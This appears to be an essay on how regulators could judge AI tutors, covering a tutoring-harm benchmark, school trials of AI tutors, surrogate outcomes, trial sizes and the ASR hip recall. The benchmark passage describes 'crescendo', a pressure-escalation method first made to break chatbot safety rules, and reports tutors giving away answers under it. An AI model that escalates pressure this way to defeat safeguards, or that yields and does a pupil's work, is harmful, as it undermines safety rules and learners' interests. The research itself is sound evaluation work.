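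The researchers sorted such failures into 11 categories. "Cognitive" harm includes cases where the tutor does the pupil's thinking for her, and "metacognitive" harm includes cases where it checks her work so readily that she never learns to check it herself. "Pedagogical relationship" harm covers pupils trusting the tutor too much, depending on it or becoming emotionally attached to it.

To build the test cases, the team took about 500 questions each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from existing collections. For the short cases, a language model added a follow-up message that tempts the tutor to teach badly. After a question about making PVC, for instance, the pupil asks for a list of the steps without the explanations. The longer cases contain five to eight messages from the pupil and use "crescendo", a technique first developed to break chatbots' safety rules by gradually raising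 the pressure. In a problem about the price of socks, the pupil says she is confused, then asks for a step-by-step explanation, demands the answer, and finally tells the tutor to solve the whole thing for her. After discarding cases that posed no real risk, the team had 3,135 short cases and 2,820 longer ones.

Three language models then judged every reply, and the majority decided whether it was harmful:

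harm rate = harmful replies ÷ all replies in that category

As a check, two doctoral students with teaching experience rated a sample of the replies. Hazra and colleagues report agreement of 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

All 11 models tested did badly. In the short cases, harm rates in most categories were usually between 60 and 93 percent. Harm rates were mostly higher in conversations, with the average rate of cognitive harm in mathematics rising from 73 to 87 percent, but factual errors became much rarer.

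The paper's best-known result is that "pedagogical failures", which refers to the relationship category, rose from 17.7 percent in short cases to 77.8 percent in conversations. These figures do not measure how often tutors give away answers, which the researchers rated separately in the short cases. There, the most careful models gave away the answer about 15 percent of the time, and one model did so in 38 percent of its chemistry replies.

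These rates don't estimate how often tutors fail in ordinary lessons, because the researchers chose cases likely to provoke failures. They also wrote the pupil's messages in advance, so the pupil stays confused even after a good hint. The conversations were longer than the short cases and also put more pressure on the tutor, so it is difficult to tell whether length or pressure made the results worse. Ten of the 11 models were open, most of them small or old by current standards, and none of the 11 was a finished tutoring product.

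The only commercial model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, did much better than the others in the short cases. Hazra and colleagues write that every model had harm rates above 60 percent in at least five categories in these cases, but their figures show GPT-5-mini above that level in no more than three categories in any subject. It lost most of its advantage in conversations. Its rate of motivational harm in physics, which includes making it easier to get an answer than to understand it, rose from 33 percent in the short cases to 98 percent in conversations.

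The method could be more useful to a regulator than the numbers. An assessor could hold the same kind of conversation with a finished tutor and fail any product that gives in by the fifth request. England's planned national benchmark for AI tutors could include such conversations. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that they would have to be long, because a test of single replies would have missed much of the problem.

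### Harmless but hard to follow

*Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on mathematics and science questions for grades 5 to 10 from Nepal's approved textbooks. People who knew Nepal's curriculum marked each answer pass or fail on seven points, including whether it was correct, whether a child of that age could follow it, and whether its examples would make sense in Nepal.

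| Model | Avoids harmful content | Correct solution | Clear for the grade | Relevant to Nepal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98% | 91% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 97% | 90% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 100% | 95% | 78% | 80% |

All four models scored perfectly on avoiding harmful content, but even the best were unclear in about one answer in eleven. The models did worst on the easiest mathematics, which was at grade 5 level. Acharya and colleagues think this is because young children need very simple, concrete explanations, which the models often failed to give.

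The perfect safety scores are limited evidence that the models are safe, because questions about photosynthesis and simple interest give a model little opportunity to say anything harmful, and nobody pretended to be a distressed child or tried to trick the software. The companies have also since replaced all four models.

*StudentBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring teaching. It randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and compared their scores before and after. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The study also assigned participants to different language models, so the same method could rank models by how much people learn from them. However, the results may not apply to younger pupils, because people who want to enter graduate school have usually chosen to study, unlike many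 ten-year-olds.

### An early warning from Turkey

Much of the current worry about AI tutors comes from a trial in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, which Bastani and colleagues published as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). The trial is the source of the 17 percent figure in the *Open Letter* against AI tutoring in England. Nearly 1,000 pupils took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some classes practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutor version of the same model, which had hints from teachers and instructions not to reveal the answer. The rest used only their books and notes.

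During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with books, and pupils with the tutor version scored 127 percent higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. Compared with the pupils who had practised with books, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower, and those who had used the tutor version scored about the same.

The models tested are out of date. The plain chatbot solved only about half of the practice problems correctly, and a current one would make far fewer mistakes. But a better model can also do more of a pupil's homework, so the result may still apply to chatbots that give pupils the answers. The safer version more than doubled practice scores without raising exam scores, so a maker that showed a regulator only pupils' scores while using the tutor would have shown almost nothing about learning.

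A newer university trial found a milder version of the same pattern. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers gave about half of 153 students on a proof-based course earlier access to an AI support system. After adjustment for previous marks, those students scored 2.6 points higher than the others on homework but about 2.5 points lower on a midterm without AI. The midterm gap was small enough to be due to chance.

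### Supervised tutoring in five British schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a small trial that Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi ran in five secondary schools in May and June 2025. It lasted seven weeks and involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils who got the first question in a mathematics unit wrong received help and tried again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a pre-written hint and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM, a Google teaching model whose every message was checked by a human tutor before it was sent.

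| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Chatting with either kind of tutor helped pupils correct a mistake much more than a hint did. The second row is more interesting because it shows how pupils answered a question on a new topic without help. Pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those tutored by humans, but the 95 percent interval ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial supports the claim that supervised AI tutoring was about as good as human tutoring on these measures, but doesn't establish that it was better.

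The tutors approved 74 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged. They found five factual errors and no harmful messages, though finding none in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,200. They stepped in most often to change the pace. One tutor described LearnLM continuing to question a pupil who had already found the answer and wanted to leave.

Many of these pupils might have given up if the human tutors hadn't edited the messages. A company that removed the tutors to save money would be selling a different product, so it couldn't use this trial to support its application for approval.

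### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

Google then tested its Gemini chatbot in ordinary lessons with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over, in 48 classes at 12 schools. Ghahramani (2026) announced the results in June in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, and Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) is the technical report. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons.

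The teachers set the aim of each lesson and wrote the first prompts for pupils to type. They paired pupils at a shared device, where one typed and the other took notes and helped think, and afterwards led a class discussion. Teachers in both groups had received the same one-day training, so training alone can't explain the result. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests.

The Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google also describes the gain from the eight-week trial as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where pupils often learn little in a year. The same 0.26 SD would equal fewer years of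 progress in a school system where pupils normally learn faster.

The effect also varied widely among pupils. Those who were already good at mathematics gained more, which Google acknowledges could widen gaps between pupils. An appendix shows an even larger difference by grade, with an effect of about +0.35 SD in grade 8 and −0.08 SD in grade 7. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so the small loss may not be real, but the trial gives no reason to expect a benefit for that grade.

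Gemini mostly behaved as a tutor should. An automated analysis of the transcripts classified 76 percent of its messages as guiding questions and 2 percent as direct solutions. Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted answers accounted for a quarter of the messages in the first week and about 1 percent by late November. Google replaced the model with a newer one for the final three weeks, so the results cannot be attributed to any single version.

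### A tutor that pupils seldom used

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a longer trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. All the pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended extra sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, scheduled daily. In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy's exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, available. The other grades had their usual extra help. Khan Academy had set Khanmigo to give hints and ask questions instead of supplying answers.

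Pupils took the district's standard mathematics test each term. Those in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations (SD) more per school year than the others. The effect was close to zero in the first year and about 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. A gain of 0.08 SD moves an average pupil from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. This gain is modest, but the licence cost about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

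It's doubtful that the AI contributed much to the gain. Oreopoulos and Low calculate that pupils learned about as much per hour as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. In the second year, for which they had a record of every message, 96 percent of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days when she practised. When she made a mistake in an exercise, she usually carried on without asking it anything.

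The messages that pupils did send were rarely about mathematical ideas:

- 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions
- 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts
- 15 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning
- 13 percent were minimal replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer
- 9 percent had nothing to do with the task, such as requests for jokes

A bare answer is sometimes appropriate, such as "48" when the tutor asks what 6 times 8 is. But pupils rarely asked about what they didn't understand, which a conversational tutor is supposed to let them do. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool is ready for a keen pupil but that "most students don't use it that way". Low engagement has also been a problem for other AI tutors. According to LA School Report, a Stanford University study of another tutoring programme found that pupils averaged about two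 minutes a week in one district and five in another, compared with the expected two 30-minute sessions.

To find out what the AI itself adds, researchers have to compare the same software with and without it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes such an experiment with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district. Pupils with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of those right. All the pupils took a test a week later, and Oreopoulos and Low describe the benefit on it as positive but small and imprecise.

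### Other trials

Rori, the tutor that works through WhatsApp, had an earlier trial in eleven schools in Ghana. Pupils who used it in two school sessions a week gained about 0.36 standard deviations more than other pupils, according to Oreopoulos and Low's review.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports British trials of Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with pupils revising for GCSE science. Pupils assigned to Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. However, 285 of the 929 pupils who took the first test missed the last one, and the control group lost more of its pupils than the Medly group. Medly's true effect could be larger than reported if the missing pupils were mainly the weaker ones, or smaller if they were mainly the stronger ones.

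University results are mixed. The students on the proof-based course did no better in their midterm. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses, and their students scored 0.32 SD higher in assessments that were mostly supervised paper exams.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | How pupils used the tutor | Compared with | Result |
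|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain chatbot | Freely, in four practice sessions | Books and notes | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Turkey, tutor version | As above, but with hints instead of answers | Books and notes | About the same exam scores |
| Five UK schools | After a mistake, with a person checking each message | Human tutors | About the same |
| Sierra Leone | In lessons that teachers planned and led | Usual lessons | +0.26 SD after eight weeks |
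| Tennessee | When they chose to, during extra practice | Usual extra help, often with other software | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| GCSE science | For revision | Usual revision | +0.33 SD |

Teachers in the Sierra Leone trial built lessons around the tutor, and their classes averaged about 15 hours with Gemini in nine weeks. In Tennessee, pupils averaged about 11 hours of Khan Academy practice in the second year and spent most of that time without talking to Khanmigo. To make Khanmigo easier to use, Khan Academy had its chat window open automatically from January 2026, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

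More use does not always lead to more learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which human tutors encouraged children to use a reading platform. The children used it more but did not learn more. How teachers use the software probably matters as well as how long pupils spend on it.

The tutor's design also affects the result. In Turkey, the same underlying model did harm when it gave answers freely but not when it gave hints. But holding back help isn't always better. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some university students an AI tutor from the start and made others read the textbook on their own first. Access to a tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations overall, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to wait. The students were adults preparing for an exam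 that rewarded good results, so they had a reason to use the tutor to learn. A rule that suits them may not suit children who want to finish their homework.

The comparison group can change the result even when the tutor and the pupils stay the same. Suppose pupils improve by 8 points in a term with an AI tutor, 7 with ordinary practice software and 5 with worksheets. The tutor's advantage is 3 points if the control group uses worksheets but only 1 if it uses the software. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other software in their control sessions. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the control classes had their normal lessons, which probably left more room for improvement.

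These explanations are plausible, but the trials do not prove them. The trials also differed in country, pupils' ages, subject and test, and none randomly assigned teachers either to lead lessons with an AI tutor or to leave pupils alone with the same tutor.

### The numbers that makers quote

Both of the big school trials produced a higher figure for pupils who used the tutor as intended than for all pupils who were supposed to use it. Google Cloud advertises the Sierra Leone result as a move from the 50th to the 64th percentile, but that figure applies to pupils who spent at least 12 hours with Gemini. Pupils in the Gemini classes as a whole moved to the 60th percentile.

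Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, similarly chose to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 SD from the Tennessee trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That figure is the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. The average effect for all students in the grades with Khan Academy that year was 0.08 SD. Khan explained where his number came from and said that his organisation had not designed or run the study.

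The higher figures are legitimate estimates, but they need an extra assumption. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of pupils reached 12 hours. The researchers in effect divided the average gain by that share:

0.26 SD ÷ 0.69 = 0.38 SD

This is correct only if pupils who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing. If ten hours also helped, the calculation attributes those pupils' gains to the pupils who reached 12 hours and overstates the effect of 12 hours.

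The lower figure, which researchers call the *intention-to-treat* effect, counts every pupil who was meant to get the tutor, whether or not they used it. A school that buys a tutor will also have pupils who are absent, bored or unwilling to type, so this figure is the better guide to what it can expect, and a regulator should require makers to print it first.

### Claims a regulator could accept

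Laboratory tests could support narrow claims about an AI tutor's behaviour. For example, a maker might show that its tutor gave a full solution before the pupil had made an attempt in fewer than 2 percent of 1,000 test conversations with pupils who kept asking for the answer. A regulator could check that claim by running its own conversations, but it should reject any further claim that pupils will learn more as a result.

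A trial could support a maker's claim about learning if the maker states the conditions. Google could fairly say that teacher-led use of Gemini for about 90 minutes a week raised mathematics scores in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, on a test at the end of the term. It couldn't claim the same for use without teachers, or for grade 7. Google and Eedi could claim results close to those of human tutors on short-term measures, as long as a qualified person checks each message. Khan Academy could claim a small benefit for its exercises combined with its tutor, Khanmigo, but not for Khanmigo alone. None of the school trials could support a claim that gains last for years.

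Even an accurate claim about an AI tutor's effect would not let another school predict its own results. The IDx-DR software itself makes the diagnosis from a photograph of an eye, so a clinic that takes good pictures of similar patients can expect similar accuracy. An AI tutor's effect also depends on how the teacher plans the lesson, how much time the school sets aside and whether pupils ask for help. The confidence interval around a trial result doesn't cover this variation, because it describes uncertainty about the average across the schools in the trial. The result at a single new school may fall well outside it.

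A regulator could reduce the problem by approving a tutor only for the uses that researchers had tested, much as the FDA limits a device to particular patients and settings. The label might specify lessons led by a teacher, pupils aged 13 or over and at least an hour a week. But the school would still have to make sure that pupils used the tutor. In Tennessee, the schools provided the time, the software and an adult in the room, and the median pupil still ignored the tutor on two-thirds of the days she practised.

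## How long it takes to know whether a tutor helped or harmed

Suppose a company starts a trial of its AI tutor in September 2027. A test the following June shows what pupils gained over the school year. To find out whether the gain lasted, researchers test the same pupils again in June 2029 and probably publish the results that autumn, when a girl who started the trial at ten is twelve. By then, the company may have changed the product many times. Alicea and McCormick warn that an AI tool under evaluation today "might look entirely different from next month's version".

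Some studies are much faster. *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* reports that Leanlab Education, an American non-profit that tests classroom technology, typically spends three to four weeks testing whether people can use a product and four to eight weeks trying it in classrooms. Its cycles of testing and revision take about eight to twelve weeks. A company could finish any of these before its product changed much. But in a few weeks researchers can measure only things like quiz scores, minutes of use and end-of-unit results, which are useful to a regulator only if they predict what pupils will know later.

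### When a quick measure is good enough

Medical regulators often accept surrogate outcomes, which they call surrogate endpoints. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* gives the example of blood pressure. Many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering it reduces the risk of stroke. The maker of a new drug can therefore measure blood pressure instead of waiting for patients to have strokes, which can make the trial shorter and smaller. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate.

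Surrogates are common in device review too. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes an analysis of the studies behind 78 heart and circulation devices that received premarket approval between 2000 and 2007. Of the studies' 213 main outcomes, 187 were surrogates. A surrogate for a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, might be whether doctors had to treat the same spot again.

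American regulators sort surrogates into three grades, which the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines:

- A *candidate* surrogate is one that researchers are still evaluating.
- A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong scientific rationale but too little clinical data to confirm it.
- A *validated* surrogate has strong clinical evidence that improving it produces a specific benefit.

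The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but it has required makers to run further trials after approval to confirm that benefit. The working group notes that such surrogates could also support the approval or clearance of devices.

Researchers need more than a correlation among patients to validate a surrogate. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) sets out three levels of evidence. The weakest is a plausible biological link. The second is evidence that patients with better results on the surrogate also have better final outcomes. The strongest is evidence from randomised trials that treatments with a bigger effect on the surrogate also have a bigger effect on the final outcome.

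The two higher levels are easy to confuse. Pupils who hand in neat homework probably get better exam marks than pupils who don't, but software that tidied everyone's homework would not raise anyone's marks. Cancer researchers have met the same problem. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, tumour shrinkage has failed as a surrogate for survival in most of the advanced solid tumours studied this way. *Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals* cites a count of 23 cancer drugs approved on surrogates between 2008 and 2012 and later tested on outcomes that matter to patients. Only five helped patients live longer.

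Kidney disease is a much better case. Patients may take 10 to 20 years to reach kidney failure, so researchers measure how fast the kidneys lose their ability to filter blood. Taylor and colleagues report that, across 66 randomised trials, treatments' effects on this rate over three years explained 97 percent of the variation in their effects on the later outcome, mostly kidney failure or a severe loss of function. There is no international agreement on how strong the link must be. German and European guidance describes a correlation of at least 0.85 as high, so the surrogate must explain at least about 72 percent of the variation to meet that threshold (0.85² ≈ 0.72).

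A surrogate that works for one treatment may not work for another. LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for deaths from heart disease in trials of statins, but it seems to predict them less well for fibrates, another class of drugs that change blood fats. So evidence about textbooks or human tutors would not be enough to validate a quick measure for AI tutors.

### Quiz scores and time on task

The scores pupils get while using an AI tutor are the easiest results for a company to collect, but they are a poor guide to how much pupils learn. In the Turkish trial, pupils who used the plain chatbot did better in practice than those who used books, but worse in the exam. A regulator who relied on those practice scores would have approved a product that did harm, though one trial can't establish a general rule.

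A rule that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 helps explain what went wrong. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* summarises it as requiring the relationship between the surrogate and the real outcome to be the same in both groups of the trial. Eight out of ten on a fractions quiz predicts a different exam result for a girl who had hints than for a girl who worked alone. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by switching the tutor off during the quiz, but a quiz on the same afternoon may still measure what pupils will have forgotten by the following week.

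Time on task is also easy to record, because the software logs it automatically. Companies and schools can show that pupils who spend more time on a product score higher, but those pupils may be keener or have more supportive teachers. To rely on this measure, a regulator would need trials in which increased use raised later attainment. The evidence is thin, and in the reading-platform experiment extra use brought no extra learning. The larger effect in Tennessee's second year is weak evidence that more practice helps, because the trial did not randomly assign pupils to more or less practice.

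Usage figures help researchers interpret a trial. If pupils hardly opened the tutor, researchers can learn little from a disappointing result about how well it could work when used properly.

### End-of-unit tests and how fast gains fade

A test taken without AI at the end of a unit is the most promising quick measure. The best evidence on whether such results last is *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025), a meta-analysis of 87 randomised trials of educational programmes. The programmes included reading and mathematics teaching, social skills lessons and drug-use prevention. They lasted about seven months on average and served children from birth to age 14. Every trial measured at least one outcome again six months or more after the programme ended.

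| When researchers measured the effect | Average effect |
|---|---|
| At the end of the programme | 0.30 SD |
| 6 to 12 months later | 0.21 SD |
| More than 1 and up to 2 years later | 0.07 SD |

The average effect stayed at around 0.10 SD in later measurements, but few studies went on that long, and those that did had started with larger effects. The later averages may therefore be too high.

Watts and colleagues also followed each effect over time and estimated how much of it remained after 6 to 12 months:

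later effect = 0.46 × effect at the end + 0.06 SD

For an effect of 0.30 SD, this gives 0.138 + 0.06, or about 0.20 SD. As a simpler rule of thumb, they suggest halving the effect. The formula works poorly for small effects. For the 0.08 SD gain in Tennessee's second year, it predicts about 0.10 SD a year later, which would mean the gain grew after pupils stopped using the software. This happens because the formula adds 0.06 SD, an average across very different programmes that Watts and colleagues warn may not carry over to new settings.

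All but 37 of the 199 effects above 0.20 SD had shrunk a year later. Programmes for older children kept more of their effect than preschool programmes, but the researchers tested so many characteristics that this difference could be due to chance. Programme length and parental involvement did little to explain which effects lasted. An earlier analysis from the same project, *Fadeout and persistence of intervention impacts on social–emotional and cognitive skills* (2024), found that social and emotional gains faded at a similar rate to cognitive gains.

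End-of-programme tests do fairly well by the standards that Taylor and colleagues describe. Children plausibly build new skills on old ones, and those with better early skills tend to have better results years later. In trials, Watts and colleagues found that differences between studies in the later effect fell by more than half once they accounted for the effect at the end of the programme. *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs of an Early Childhood Mathematics*, which combined several trials of one preschool programme, also found that the effect at the end strongly predicted the effect a year later.

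However, the predictions are imprecise. On average, 46 percent of an effect lasted, with a standard deviation between studies of 24 percentage points. If those shares follow a bell curve, the share that lasted would be between almost nothing and 93 percent in about 95 percent of studies. A regulator who knew only that a tutor had added 0.30 SD by June could not tell whether pupils would keep most of that gain or lose it.

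The trials also came from reviews published between 2015 and 2020, before schools had AI tutors based on large language models. If pupils get used to such a tutor's help, their gains might fade faster than the average. An end-of-unit test taken without AI would therefore probably count as a reasonably likely surrogate, but not a validated one. Even that overrates a test given after two weeks of fractions, since the shortest programme in the meta-analysis lasted a month.

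An effect can fade even when pupils remember what they learned, because it is a gap between two groups and closes when the other group catches up. In the preschool mathematics trials, effects faded faster at sites where children learned more in the following year, which fits this explanation. If an AI tutor teaches a girl to add fractions in May and her friend learns it from a teacher in October, the tutor's effect disappears even though both girls can now do it.

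A gain that disappears from test scores may still have been worthwhile. Watts and colleagues mention early childhood programmes that seem to have improved people's adult lives even though the effects on cognitive skills had faded. Researchers would have to wait at least a decade to learn whether an AI tutor had done the same.

### How many schools a trial needs

Since no quick measure is fully reliable, a regulator might ask for a trial with a proper follow-up. Researchers often have to assign the tutor to whole schools, because teachers plan lessons for a whole class and pupils share what they have. The trial must then be much larger, because pupils at the same school resemble one another in ways that affect their scores, so 60 pupils from one school provide less information than 60 from 60 schools.

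Researchers plan such trials around the *minimum detectable effect size*, which Hedges (2022) defines as the smallest effect that a design can detect with a given probability. For a trial that randomly assigns schools, the formula is:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √{[ρ(1 − A) + (1 − ρ)(1 − B) ÷ n] ÷ [P(1 − P) × J]}

- J is the number of schools, and n is the number of pupils tested in each.
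- P is the share of schools that get the tutor.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of the variance in scores that lies between schools rather than between pupils at the same school.
- A is the share of the variance between schools that pupils' earlier scores explain, and B is the same for the variance within schools.
- The multiplier 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size (the trial's "power") at the usual 5 percent significance level. It is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, two values from the bell curve.

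Suppose half the schools get the tutor, researchers test 60 pupils in each school, 15 percent of the variance lies between schools, and earlier scores explain half the variance at each level. The between-school part is 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.075. The within-school part is 0.85 × 0.5 ÷ 60, or about 0.007. Together they make about 0.082, and dividing by P(1 − P), which is 0.25, gives 0.328. Rearranging the formula then gives the number of schools:

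J = 2.8² × 0.328 ÷ effect² = 2.57 ÷ effect²

Researchers need about 65 schools and 3,900 pupils to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. To detect an effect half that size, they need about 258 schools and 15,480 pupils, roughly four times as many.

| Design | Schools to detect 0.2 SD | Schools to detect 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 65 | 258 |
| 120 pupils tested per school instead of 60 | 62 | 247 |
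| No earlier scores available | 129 | 515 |
| 25 percent of variance between schools instead of 15 | 103 | 412 |

Doubling the number of pupils in each school hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between schools. Good records of pupils' earlier scores help far more. The figures assume that no school drops out, and they are slightly too low for the smaller trials because the multiplier there should be a little above 2.8.

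Researchers need far fewer pupils if they randomly assign individuals within each school. Under the same assumptions, and if the tutor works equally well everywhere, about 1,330 pupils would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. This design suits homework or revision better than lessons that a teacher builds around the tutor. The Sierra Leone trial instead assigned classes within schools, which is partly why 12 schools were enough to show an effect. Judging by the width of its confidence interval, though, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.33 SD or more.

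A trial needs more schools to detect a gain that has partly faded. Suppose a tutor adds 0.2 SD by June and half of that remains a year later. A trial with 65 schools has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain in June but only about a 29 percent chance of detecting the remaining gain a year later. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the remaining gain, a company would need 258 schools from the start. England's testbeds will include more than 1,000 schools and colleges, so they could hold perhaps three trials of that size at once.

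The same numbers apply to harm. A tutor that set pupils back by 0.1 SD would move the average pupil from the 50th to about the 46th percentile, and researchers would need 258 schools to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small trial therefore does not show that the tutor is harmless.

### A hip implant that took seven years to withdraw

Some medical devices, like AI tutors, can take a long time to show their faults, so slow results alone don't make tutors a different kind of product. An infusion pump that delivers the wrong dose shows its fault quickly, but many patients keep an implant for decades, and some implants fail slowly. Metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, are an example.

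In 2003, Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy Orthopaedics introduced a metal-on-metal artificial hip called the ASR. Surgeons wanted implants for younger, more active patients, who wear out ordinary artificial hips sooner. One version capped the worn end of the thigh bone with metal, and another replaced the whole joint. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) reports that both reached the European market on the grounds that they were similar to implants already on sale.

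The FDA never approved the cap version, but it cleared the total hip system in August 2005 through the 510(k) process. The device was in class III, the highest risk class, but the FDA did not yet require premarket approval for this old category of implant. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) bases its claim of equivalence to earlier devices on similarities in design, materials and intended use, and cites no clinical trial. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of earlier clearances behind such an implant and found 95 different devices. Redberg, a cardiologist, pointed out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that a new device can be cleared as equivalent to one its maker has voluntarily recalled.

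Makers of metal-on-metal hips had given the FDA laboratory tests of how fast the metal would wear. These tests were in effect a surrogate for years of walking. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that failed hips had worn more than the tests predicted. The wear released tiny metal particles that could damage the tissue around the joint.

National registries exposed the problem. A joint registry records which implant each patient received, and records it again if a surgeon has to replace the implant, which is called a revision. Its staff can then compare the revision rates of different models. The timeline for the ASR, mostly from Wienroth and colleagues, is:

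| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | DePuy introduces the ASR |
| 2007 | The Australian registry reports a high revision rate |
| 2008 | Surgeons and engineers raise concerns at conferences and in journals |
| 2009 | The registry for England and Wales reports that 7.5 percent of ASR cap implants needed revision within three years; DePuy's hip leaves the Australian market |
| 2010 | The MHRA issues a warning about all metal-on-metal hips in April; DePuy recalls the ASR worldwide in August |

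The recall came seven years after the launch and three years after the first registry warning. By then, about 93,000 people had received the implant, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. *Framing the failure of medical implants* (Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) reports a ten-year revision rate of 44 percent.

Part of the delay was unavoidable, because hip implants take some years to wear out. The rest came from how people responded. DePuy at first advised surgeons to change how they positioned the implant. Wienroth and colleagues argue that the MHRA could have called for a halt once the 2009 figures were public. DePuy has never accepted that the hip was defective, though in 2013 Johnson & Johnson offered about $2.47 billion to settle some 8,000 American claims. In 2011 the FDA ordered all five American makers of metal-on-metal total hips to conduct follow-up studies.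 It did not require premarket approval until 2016, and no metal-on-metal total hip now has that approval.

### Why failed hips are easier to count

Slow harm therefore also occurs with medical devices, and the device system handled it badly in this case. The important difference from education is that someone can count failed hips. Wienroth and colleagues give the British benchmark at the time as roughly 1 percent of implants revised per year, or 3 percent after three years. Among 1,000 patients, that would be 30 revisions, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 11 in either direction. At the ASR's rate there would be 75, so a registry with 1,000 ASR patients could show the problem clearly.

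Comparisons from implant registries need care because surgeons do not choose implants at random. They gave metal hips to younger patients, who tend to need revision sooner with any implant. *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* (Smith, Dieppe and colleagues, 2012) therefore compared similar patients in records of about 402,000 operations. Among younger women, 6.1 percent of metal-on-metal hips of one size needed revision within five years, compared with 1.6 percent of a common type with a plastic lining. Differences between patients would not easily explain so large a gap.

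Maniatopoulos and colleagues note that blood tests could reveal a failing hip implant in a patient who felt no pain. A count of revision operations misses such patients until they have surgery. Art Sedrakyan, a researcher at Weill Cornell Medical College, warned that registries cannot replace good studies done before a device is sold. In a comment quoted in the University of Bristol's *Latest data confirms high failure rates for metal-on-metal hip replacements* (2012), he said that evidence on the metal hips took four to five years to build up, and that more than 500,000 Americans were left with implants at higher risk of failing.

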